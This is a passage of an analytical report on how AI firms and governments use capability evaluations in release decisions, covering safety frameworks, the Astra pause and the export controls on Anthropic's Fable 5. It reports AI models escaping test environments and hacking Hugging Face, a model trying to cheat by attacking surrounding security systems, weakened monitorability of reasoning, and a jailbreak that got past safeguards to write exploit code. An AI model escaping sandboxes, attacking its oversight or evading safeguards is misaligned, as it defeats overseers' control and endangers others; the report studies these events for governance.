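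People may also disagree about the losses. For one form of tuberculosis, calculations suggest that doctors should start treatment once the probability of disease passes about 2% to 3%. Most doctors say they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. One likely reason is that they feel worse about harming a healthy patient with unnecessary treatment than about leaving a sick one untreated. In a Rwandan study of 28 health professionals, including cost and regret in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) note in *The threshold model revisited* that the original method did not explicitly consider decision-makers' values. A more accurate test wouldn't settle how much weight regret deserves, or how a company should weigh a delayed launch against harm to strangers.

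*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) suggests analysing a whole class of possible losses when the losses are uncertain. In the example, the strong test can change the choice if the harm from a dangerous release is between 15 and 365, so two executives who put the harm at 50 and 300 can still agree to run the test.

Guo and colleagues also distinguish between what an ideal user could gain from information and what real people actually gain. The 2.65 in the example is the gain for an ideal user. A company whose safety committee misunderstands the result, or whose chief executive ignores it, will gain less.

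### Several tests and several decision-makers

A test that is worth nothing by itself may be worth running if another can follow it. Suppose the company runs the weak test and, if the result is negative, runs a second, equally weak test with independent errors. Two negative results lower the probability of danger to 4.2%, just below the 5% needed to skip safeguards. Together the tests are worth about 0.5, before subtracting their cost. *The Value of Sequential Information* makes the general point that a first result has extra value because it helps a decision-maker choose whether to pay for more information.

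But if both tests use the same prompts and the same token budget, a dangerous model that passes one will probably pass the other. In the extreme case, the second test adds nothing and the probability of danger stays at 6.5%. A committee that treated the results as independent would still calculate 4.2% and drop the safeguards. Its expected loss would be 6.15, worse than the 5 without any test. Amin and colleagues call this error correlation neglect. They studied people who take advice from AI and showed mathematically that the error can make informative advice harmful. For example, a doctor might count a laboratory result twice, once directly and once through an AI recommendation that already reflects it.

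A test can also leave one party worse off when another party makes the decision. If the company runs the strong test and skips safeguards after a negative result, its expected loss falls from 5 to 2.35, but the expected loss based on the regulator's estimate of the harm rises from 5 to 11.35. The regulator would prefer that the company had never run the test, unless the regulator could require safeguards whatever the result.

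A test result must also arrive before a model's release to change the release decision. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to clarify the biological risk, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A late result may still improve the company's initial estimate of the next model's risk.

### A calculation based on real releases

Besides adding safeguards, companies can, for example, let people who defend computer systems use a model before everyone else. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) calculates how long that head start should last. It treats the release as a game in which an AI company moves first, and a defender and an attacker then race over flaws in software. The company tries to limit the harm to the defender, but it is worse off for every week that it keeps the model from the public.

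The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write code that exploits it, or work backwards from a patch the defender has shipped. Each side attempts one step a week, with a chance of success that depends on its AI model. By the paper's estimates for a single flaw, if both sides have Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an attacker who doesn't rely on a patch needs about 11.7 weeks on average to be ready, and the defender needs about 13.2 weeks to ship. If both have the stronger Mythos Preview, the times fall to 7.1 and 10.2 weeks, so the attacker's lead roughly doubles. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the defender ships after 10.2 weeks, before an attacker with the older model is ready.

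In the full game with two flaws, the best policy for Mythos Preview was to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access. Compared with an immediate public release, this lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. But little of the calculation is based on direct measurement.

| Input | Source of the value |
|---|---|
| How fast users install patches | Published data showing an average of 63 days to fix a flaw |
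| Number of flaws, length of the game, damage per attack | The researchers' choice |
| Cost of delay and of each defensive action | A range of values, because there are no public data |
| Chance of success at each step with each AI model | Estimates by a simulated panel of experts |

The panel consisted of five invented security experts, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They estimated weekly chances of success from benchmark scores and system cards. Landolt and colleagues used the spread of these estimates to represent uncertainty. This spread may be too narrow, because five characters played by the same model probably share some of its mistakes.

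They then repeated the calculation with abilities drawn at random from the panel's range, for four successive pairs of models and a single flaw. Early access for defenders was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the draws. This suggests that, if the rest of the game is right, measuring abilities more precisely would seldom change whether to give defenders early access, but it could change how long that access should last. For the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, the best period ranged from 2 to 15 weeks in the middle 80% of the draws. The best period also depended on the number of flaws. For Mythos Preview, it was 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 with two.

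Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. Landolt and colleagues note that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reportedly used this access to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before the public release. This case is consistent with the calculation about who should get the model first, but it can't confirm the 24-week estimate, and it doesn't show that test results led Anthropic to choose early access.

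Evaluators also have reason to measure more than attacks, because in this calculation harm to defenders depended most on how well a model could write and test patches. A test like AISI's 32-step network attack measures neither ability, so a company that relied on it alone would know little about two of the abilities that matter most in deciding when to release a model.

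## How AI companies use evaluation results

Outsiders can't observe a company's release decisions, but they can compare its published rules for making them with what it later did. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing organisation METR, lists twelve developers with a published safety framework. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind prescribe roughly the same steps from a threat model to a decision, and each leaves the company a lot of discretion in following them.

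### From threat model to test score

Each company starts by choosing which dangers to cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. An area qualifies only if OpenAI can describe a plausible path to severe harm and measure the ability involved. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it didn't meet these criteria, so an alarming score on a persuasion test would not trigger any action under the framework.

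The other two companies chose differently. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and for automated research, but none for hacking. Each company therefore decides, before anyone runs a test, which results can cross a threshold.

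The thresholds are mostly descriptions in words. OpenAI's two levels are High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and it needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability opens up a new route to severe harm, and it needs safeguards even during development. In hacking, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws and write working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a goal. OpenAI doesn't define how many systems count as "many". Google's hacking threshold is even vaguer, referring only to "sufficient uplift" with attacks that could contribute to severe harm.

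Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to being numerical. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic revised this wording in April and again in July, when it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down by as much. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

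Because nobody can test such descriptions directly, OpenAI and Google use scores as warning signs. OpenAI runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand to suggest that the model may have crossed the actual capability threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, and treats the result as a lower bound on what people will eventually get the model to do. It can follow up with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or red-teaming by experts. Google sets "alert thresholds", which a model should reach before it reaches the critical level. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, Google may reset the alert.

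In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from a capability threshold, partly because its most accurate tests kept changing. In its current policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it can't give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

### Who judges the result

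At OpenAI, evaluation scores go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it can weigh a score against doubts about the test that produced it. Google also warns that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

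Once a company finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. Google requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's committee reviews a second report, which lists how the harm could occur and how well each safeguard works. The companies may also take their rivals into account. OpenAI can lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, as long as it says publicly that it is doing so, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

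| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the evidence | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report | Internal experts, with outside ones "as needed" |
| Who makes the final decision | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" |
| What the board can do | Reverse the decision | Approve or reject the report if the case rests largely on rivals' risks | Not specified |
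| What outsiders learn | Tests, results and reasons for major releases, with redactions | A Risk Report every three to six months, with redactions | Google aims to tell governments about serious risks it has not mitigated |

OpenAI's committee can't block a release, because the company's leadership can decide without it. The leadership also appoints the committee's members, for one-year terms. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects company directors. The board and the Trust must both approve when Anthropic argues that it should go ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks.

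Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version of the Risk Report omits important information, though the trust can ask for one at any time. Google doesn't say which person or committee decides. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and criticises Google for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

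In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe how deployment decisions fit into ordinary risk management. An organisation first sets criteria for how much risk it will accept, then analyses the risk and compares the result with those criteria. It decides on deployment as part of that comparison. They warn that AI developers' safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it.

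In their frameworks, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each state in advance what level of ability will concern them, but not how much risk they will accept once a model reaches that level. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google wants the risk at "an acceptable level", and Anthropic asks whether the benefits justify it. When a model reaches a threshold, the company's leaders therefore still have to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

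### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Anthropic once set a firmer consequence for crossing a threshold. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

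In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. Its main reason is that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

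Anthropic gave reasons besides the ambiguity of its test results. American politics had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to build some of the protections Anthropic expected to need at higher levels. For example, RAND had judged that the highest grade of security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

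Anthropic's old policy required it to pause if a model was dangerous enough and the company lacked the safeguards for it. Now the requirement also depends on its competitors. In two situations, Anthropic promises to delay a model that crosses the automated-research threshold. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it can't yet make a strong argument that its own is safe. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Test results alone therefore can't require Anthropic to pause, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

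The argument about competitors is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". A company that only wanted to avoid an expensive pause could have given the same reasons. However, Anthropic kept the commitments it knew how to meet, including its protections against biological and chemical weapons.

Those protections are also some of the better evidence that a threshold can change what a company does. Anthropic says that, to comply with the policy, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic is reporting its own success here, but it points to a specific product that it built because of the rule.

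### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. According to FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI's Cybersecurity-Focused GPT-5.4-Cyber Model Marks Strategic Shift in Capability-Gating* (2026), the company confirmed that it did so because of "exploitation risks".

Test results fit that reason, since AISI found in the same month that the model got further than any other through a network attack AISI had simulated. It isn't clear whether Anthropic had this result when it decided, or which of its own tests mattered most. Anthropic may also have had other motives. A very capable model may cost too much to offer to everyone, and a restricted release lets a company learn from a few customers before it commits to a price.

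Later events make Anthropic's stated reason more likely. Mint, an Indian newspaper, reported that Anthropic released a more heavily safeguarded version of Mythos in June, and that Dianne Penn, a product manager, said the company had been "deliberately more conservative" with it. If cost had been the only obstacle, extra safeguards would not have helped. The decision to keep Mythos off general sale was probably instrumental use, because Anthropic would probably have sold a model that was much worse at hacking. This classification is only moderately secure, since it rests on the company's explanation and the order of events.

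The July version of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, and the company's notes on changes since April list no removal of one. So Anthropic seems to have held back its most prominent restricted model over a danger it had set no threshold for.

### OpenAI's pause on Astra

The evidence on OpenAI's model Astra is much fuller, but two events overlapped. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* explains that GPT-5.6 Sol and another OpenAI model first escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved. Then, in early August, OpenAI's tests of Astra raised a separate concern.

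| Date in 2026 | Event or result | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7 August | Models under test hack Hugging Face | Pauses research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet |
| 7 August | Tests can't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra | Pauses Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Checks of safeguards continue | Reports a two-week training pause and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
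| 28 August | New security requirements are in place | Restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | Further tests place Astra at Critical | Judges the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | | Begins releasing Astra |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the test result and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons for slowing down. The slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the same pause as a response to the break-in. The break-in alone might well have been enough to prompt the pause, so it is unclear what the test result changed.

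OpenAI did adopt one measure because of the test result. It already monitored training and evaluation runs that involved tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When it concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. It had not required the same monitoring for Sol, which it had rated High, and it probably would not have done so for Astra if Astra had also been rated clearly High. This makes the extension a well-supported example of instrumental use.

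OpenAI announced the restrictions the day after it reached its conclusion. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the slowdown. Mint called the slowdown one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back a model's development over security concerns.

OpenAI had other reasons to act publicly. Its models had just broken into another company, and the White House, which OpenAI briefed on the delay, was working on a review process for powerful models. The announcement was also good advertising, since a model that may be a critical danger must be very capable. These motives could explain why OpenAI announced the restrictions so prominently, but not the details of its monitoring rules.

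### How OpenAI decided Astra was ready

In August, OpenAI gathered stronger evidence of Astra's abilities. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks on known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that the model had crossed the Critical threshold.

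This evidence made Astra look more dangerous than it had on 7 August, but OpenAI still released the model two days after publishing the evidence. The reason was its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

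Neither result shows that release was safe. With a refusal rate of 91.5%, someone who keeps trying could still get through, so OpenAI also relied on classifiers and on monitoring the model's written reasoning. But Patience (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, points out that the system card recorded a real decline in how easily people could monitor that reasoning for signs of misaligned behaviour. The decline weakened this protection, but OpenAI still released the model. AISI's finding on supply-chain attacks was also less favourable than the results of OpenAI's own tests of Astra's behaviour.

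OpenAI released Astra in stages. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that vetted organisations in a security programme called Daybreak got access first. Paying customers complained, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "messy rollout" and promised wider access soon. Test results probably affected when OpenAI released Astra and who could use its hacking abilities, which would again be instrumental use. It is unknown whether any realistic result would have made OpenAI cancel the model.

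OpenAI's framework seems to require more than the company did. When a model is at Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. In its defence, the August finding was preliminary, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not yet formally classified the model. By the time it did, OpenAI had written stricter security requirements.

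But those requirements came late. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had any model at this level, and the detailed examples of safeguards in the 2025 version are for High models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August. So OpenAI had fixed the level of ability in advance, but it worked out what protection was enough while it was preparing to release the model and customers were waiting for it. It may have had no better option, because nobody had built safeguards for such a model before.

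Outside experts disagreed about whether the pause did much good. Nick Mo, who runs a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that openly available models already have similar abilities, so limiting access mainly hinders legitimate users. John Strand, who owns another security firm, thought AI companies couldn't be trusted to police themselves, since they had warned more than a year earlier that safeguards were needed and then failed to add them.

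OpenAI held back another model soon afterwards. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported on 29 September that GPT-6.1 was likely to face delays. This suggests the Astra pause wasn't an exception, but we don't know which test, if any, led to the decision, so it's unclear how OpenAI used evaluation results, if at all.

### Google's limited release of Gemini 4 Argon

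The next day, 30 September, Google announced that for now it would release its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a limited group. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) gives safety as the reason but doesn't link the decision to a particular score or threshold.

A worrying test result may have led to the restriction, but Google's framework allows other explanations. Google normally assesses a new model against its critical levels before releasing it outside the company. It may skip that assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if its governance function accepts the risk. A limited release can therefore follow from a bad result, unfinished tests or a decision to test later. Google may also have been responding to its rivals, since both OpenAI and Anthropic had restricted models that year,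 or to events of the summer, when Google's models were among those that escaped from test environments.

Instrumental use is the best guess, because a company loses revenue by withholding its best model and so needs a substantial reason to do it. But outsiders can't be sure, because Google could have chosen a small first release for commercial reasons and then described it as a safety measure. Any test results it cited would then have been used symbolically, and the announcement would have been the same.

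### Anthropic's delays in November

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. The confusion is understandable because Amodei wrote about several delays, which don't all relate to test results in the same way.

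Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said this was because the classifiers meant to catch misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. If his account is accurate, this is fairly clearly instrumental use, since a finding about safeguards led to a specific action and a better finding would presumably have allowed the releases to go ahead. He gave no figures for the classifiers or the standard, so outsiders can't check how far short the classifiers fell. In a third decision, Anthropic limited employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

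The training delay is harder to classify. A company can't test a model that it hasn't trained, so any evidence had to come from earlier models. Amodei cited no result that would have let training start on time if it had come out differently. The delay was most likely a conceptual use of evaluation results. After a summer in which several companies' models had escaped from tests, and with its own classifiers falling short, Anthropic may have come to see the next step as riskier than before. That would fit Amodei's statement about incidents, since a company's view can change gradually without any one event causing it.

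Politics may also explain the delay. Amodei used the essay to argue for government powers to pause training, less than a month after an election in which many voters had turned against AI, and he hoped the delay would encourage other companies to call for a larger halt. Anthropic could have wanted to set an example regardless of its test results, so the case for classifying the delay as conceptual use is weak. Amodei said that the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January, but he didn't say what result would satisfy the company. A published standard would have let outsiders see in January whether the tests affected the decision.

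### Whether thresholds bind companies

One view is that when a model crosses a threshold, the company has to do something it would otherwise have avoided. Astra and Anthropic's protections against biological weapons support this view. In both cases, the company described the level of ability before its model approached it, and then accepted real disadvantages. The other view is that executives decide on wider grounds, including competition, politics and their confidence in their own engineers, and use thresholds only to organise that judgment.

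Companies' behaviour as they approach a threshold supports the second view. OpenAI was rewriting its framework while Astra approached the Critical level. Before reaching the levels where it expected compliance to be hardest, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause, and it said openly that this was why it acted then. Anthropic's decisions on Mythos Preview and its next training run are weaker evidence. The company held back though no threshold required it to, but a company can sometimes do more than a rule demands and still be bound by that rule.

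Thresholds seem to constrain companies to some extent. When a model approaches one, the company has to stop and examine the model, explain itself in public and add protections that it knows how to build. But the company decides when the threshold applies and when its protections are sufficient, so thresholds constrain the final decision much less. This conclusion rests on a few cases at two companies, which supplied most of the evidence themselves.

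The size of the burden may explain the pattern. OpenAI kept to most of its rule when that meant a few weeks' delay and more computing power, and Anthropic added its biological safeguards when it considered the burden reasonable. Anthropic changed its rule when it foresaw a pause that could let competitors overtake it. A clearer test would come if a model crossed a threshold when no adequate safeguards existed and a rival was about to release a similar model. If the company still delayed its release, it would be hard to argue that its threshold was only a guide.

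## How governments use evaluation results

A company that writes its own thresholds can also decide whether a model has crossed them, but it cannot waive the consequences that a government attaches to a test result. The European Union has gone furthest, with an AI Act that lets officials evaluate a model themselves and make a company restrict or withdraw it. The United States has no such law, but it made the most drastic government decision of 2026. In June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide.

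| System | What a company has to do | What can follow from a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| US testing by CAISI | Nothing by law; five developers give access voluntarily | Advice to the company and to other agencies |
| US review under the June 2026 order | Nothing by law | Officials help choose the model's first users |
| US export controls | Get a licence if the Commerce Department demands one | Loss of foreign users, and in practice perhaps all users |
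| US accord of September 2026 | Nothing by law; six companies promised outside audits | A report to the company's board |
| UK testing by AISI | Nothing by law | Advice to the company and to ministers |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the most capable models and reduce serious risks | Orders to add protections or withdraw the model, and fines |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Fines if the company breaks its own framework or misleads the public |

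### What CAISI's tests can lead to

On 5 May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI, the US government's testing body, early access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. Its tests cover hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons.

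None of those assessments could block a release. The agreements are voluntary, and Congress hasn't given CAISI a permanent legal basis. A bad result matters only if the company or another agency acts on it, and companies sometimes do. Anthropic gave CAISI and Britain's AISI several versions of the classifiers that guard its models, including before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found a range of vulnerabilities, and Anthropic says the findings helped it strengthen the classifiers. This is instrumental use of a government result, though it informed the design of a safeguard rather than a decision about whether to release a model.

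CAISI's published findings could also inform purchasers, state officials and researchers, but the White House halted publication in 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department removed the details from its website within a week of the May announcement. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that White House officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order. CAISI continued to evaluate models for the government. Some officials thought that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, wanted more control over testing, so the halt may have had little to do with the quality of CAISI's work.

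### The June executive order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June, gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and use it to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials.

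The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before giving other "trusted partners" early access, and work with officials to choose those partners. The Associated Press (2026) described the 30 days as coming before the model's public release, but the order puts them before the other partners get access, which could be much earlier.

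The main consequence of a high score on the benchmark is therefore that officials may help choose the model's first users. The order creates no licence or preclearance requirement, so a developer can decline to take part. A hacking test is well suited to deciding who should get a model first. Landolt and colleagues tried to calculate something similar, namely how long defenders should have a model before everyone else.

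Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 one week after Trump signed the order, when the agencies still had more than seven weeks to finish the benchmark and the framework. But several sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

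Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had also warned that narrower jailbreaks probably existed, because no developer knows how to prevent them all. A source close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the planned release on 9 June, and that the government had not objected.

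Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes in detail what followed. Amazon told Anthropic about the problem. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

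The next day, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model. Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

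The Commerce Department can use such a letter to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public rule-making. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the letter relied on powers over emerging technologies and on the risk of use by foreign military intelligence. Neither power depends on a score or a capability threshold.

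Lawyers disagreed about whether those powers covered the case. Mayer Brown pointed to three earlier official opinions that using software remotely is not an export, and companies had relied on those opinions. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible but the facts "murky". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

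### What each side says happened

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's position, and unnamed officials added to it in the press. Anthropic's account comes from its own statements and from unnamed people close to the company. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also describes a report that a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak.

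| Question | Government side | Anthropic side | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much warning did Anthropic get? | Officials spent hours trying to persuade it to withdraw the model | A call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat | The letter arrived later that afternoon |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Its chief executive refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | It never refused to fix anything | The calls were private |
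| How serious was the jailbreak? | It made a cyber weapon operable | It exposed a few minor flaws that other models could also find | Anthropic described the findings; the government released no evaluation with its order |
| Had a Chinese-linked group used it? | Officials suspected so, according to unnamed sources | Officials never raised this with the company | Nobody has explained the basis for the suspicion |

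Amazon found some way past the safeguards, the government learned of it from Amazon, and the Commerce Department acted the next day. Nobody disputes these facts, but people disagree about how serious the finding was, which an evaluation could have helped to settle.

A bipartisan group of four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked Lutnick on 18 June for the evaluations and red-team reports behind his decision. They also asked whether only Anthropic's models had the worrying ability, whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, and what would make it lift the controls. With a published threshold, some of these questions would have had answers before the launch.

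### The disputed comparison

The red teams that tested Fable 5 before its launch looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. They also compared its safeguards with those on earlier models, and Anthropic says Fable 5's were substantially more effective. Amazon's researchers tested whether they could get the model to do something its safeguards were meant to block. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Both results can be correct, because safeguards can resist every universal jailbreak testers try and still fail in a particular case.

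Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same things. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had given users nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

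Officials used a different baseline, treating Mythos as the level at which a model becomes a national security threat. One told Axios that other models on the market did not surpass it. In the officials' view, the jailbreak mattered because Fable 5 had Mythos's abilities behind its safeguards. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic denies that the technique exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

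Anthropic's baseline is the better one for deciding whether the outputs in Amazon's report were dangerous. If anyone can get the same exploit from an older model, withdrawing Fable 5 does little to keep it from attackers. But matching a few outputs does not show the most that an attacker could do with the same jailbreak. Decision-makers still need to know whether it could also produce more dangerous outputs that older models can't.

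To find out who was right, testers would have had to use the jailbreak on hacking tasks that only a Mythos-level model can complete. Failure after a serious effort at elicitation would have supported Anthropic's position, while success would have supported the government's. Anthropic's post explains why the company considered the jailbreak minor but doesn't describe such a test, and the government didn't publish one with its order.

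Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had got the model to do things that defenders of computer systems need it to do. Moussouris is an outside expert, but Anthropic gave her the report. Her comments cover what the researchers did with the model, not everything an attacker might do with it.

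### How the controls ended

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes him as having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for those partners. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, which makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who could use the model.

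The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

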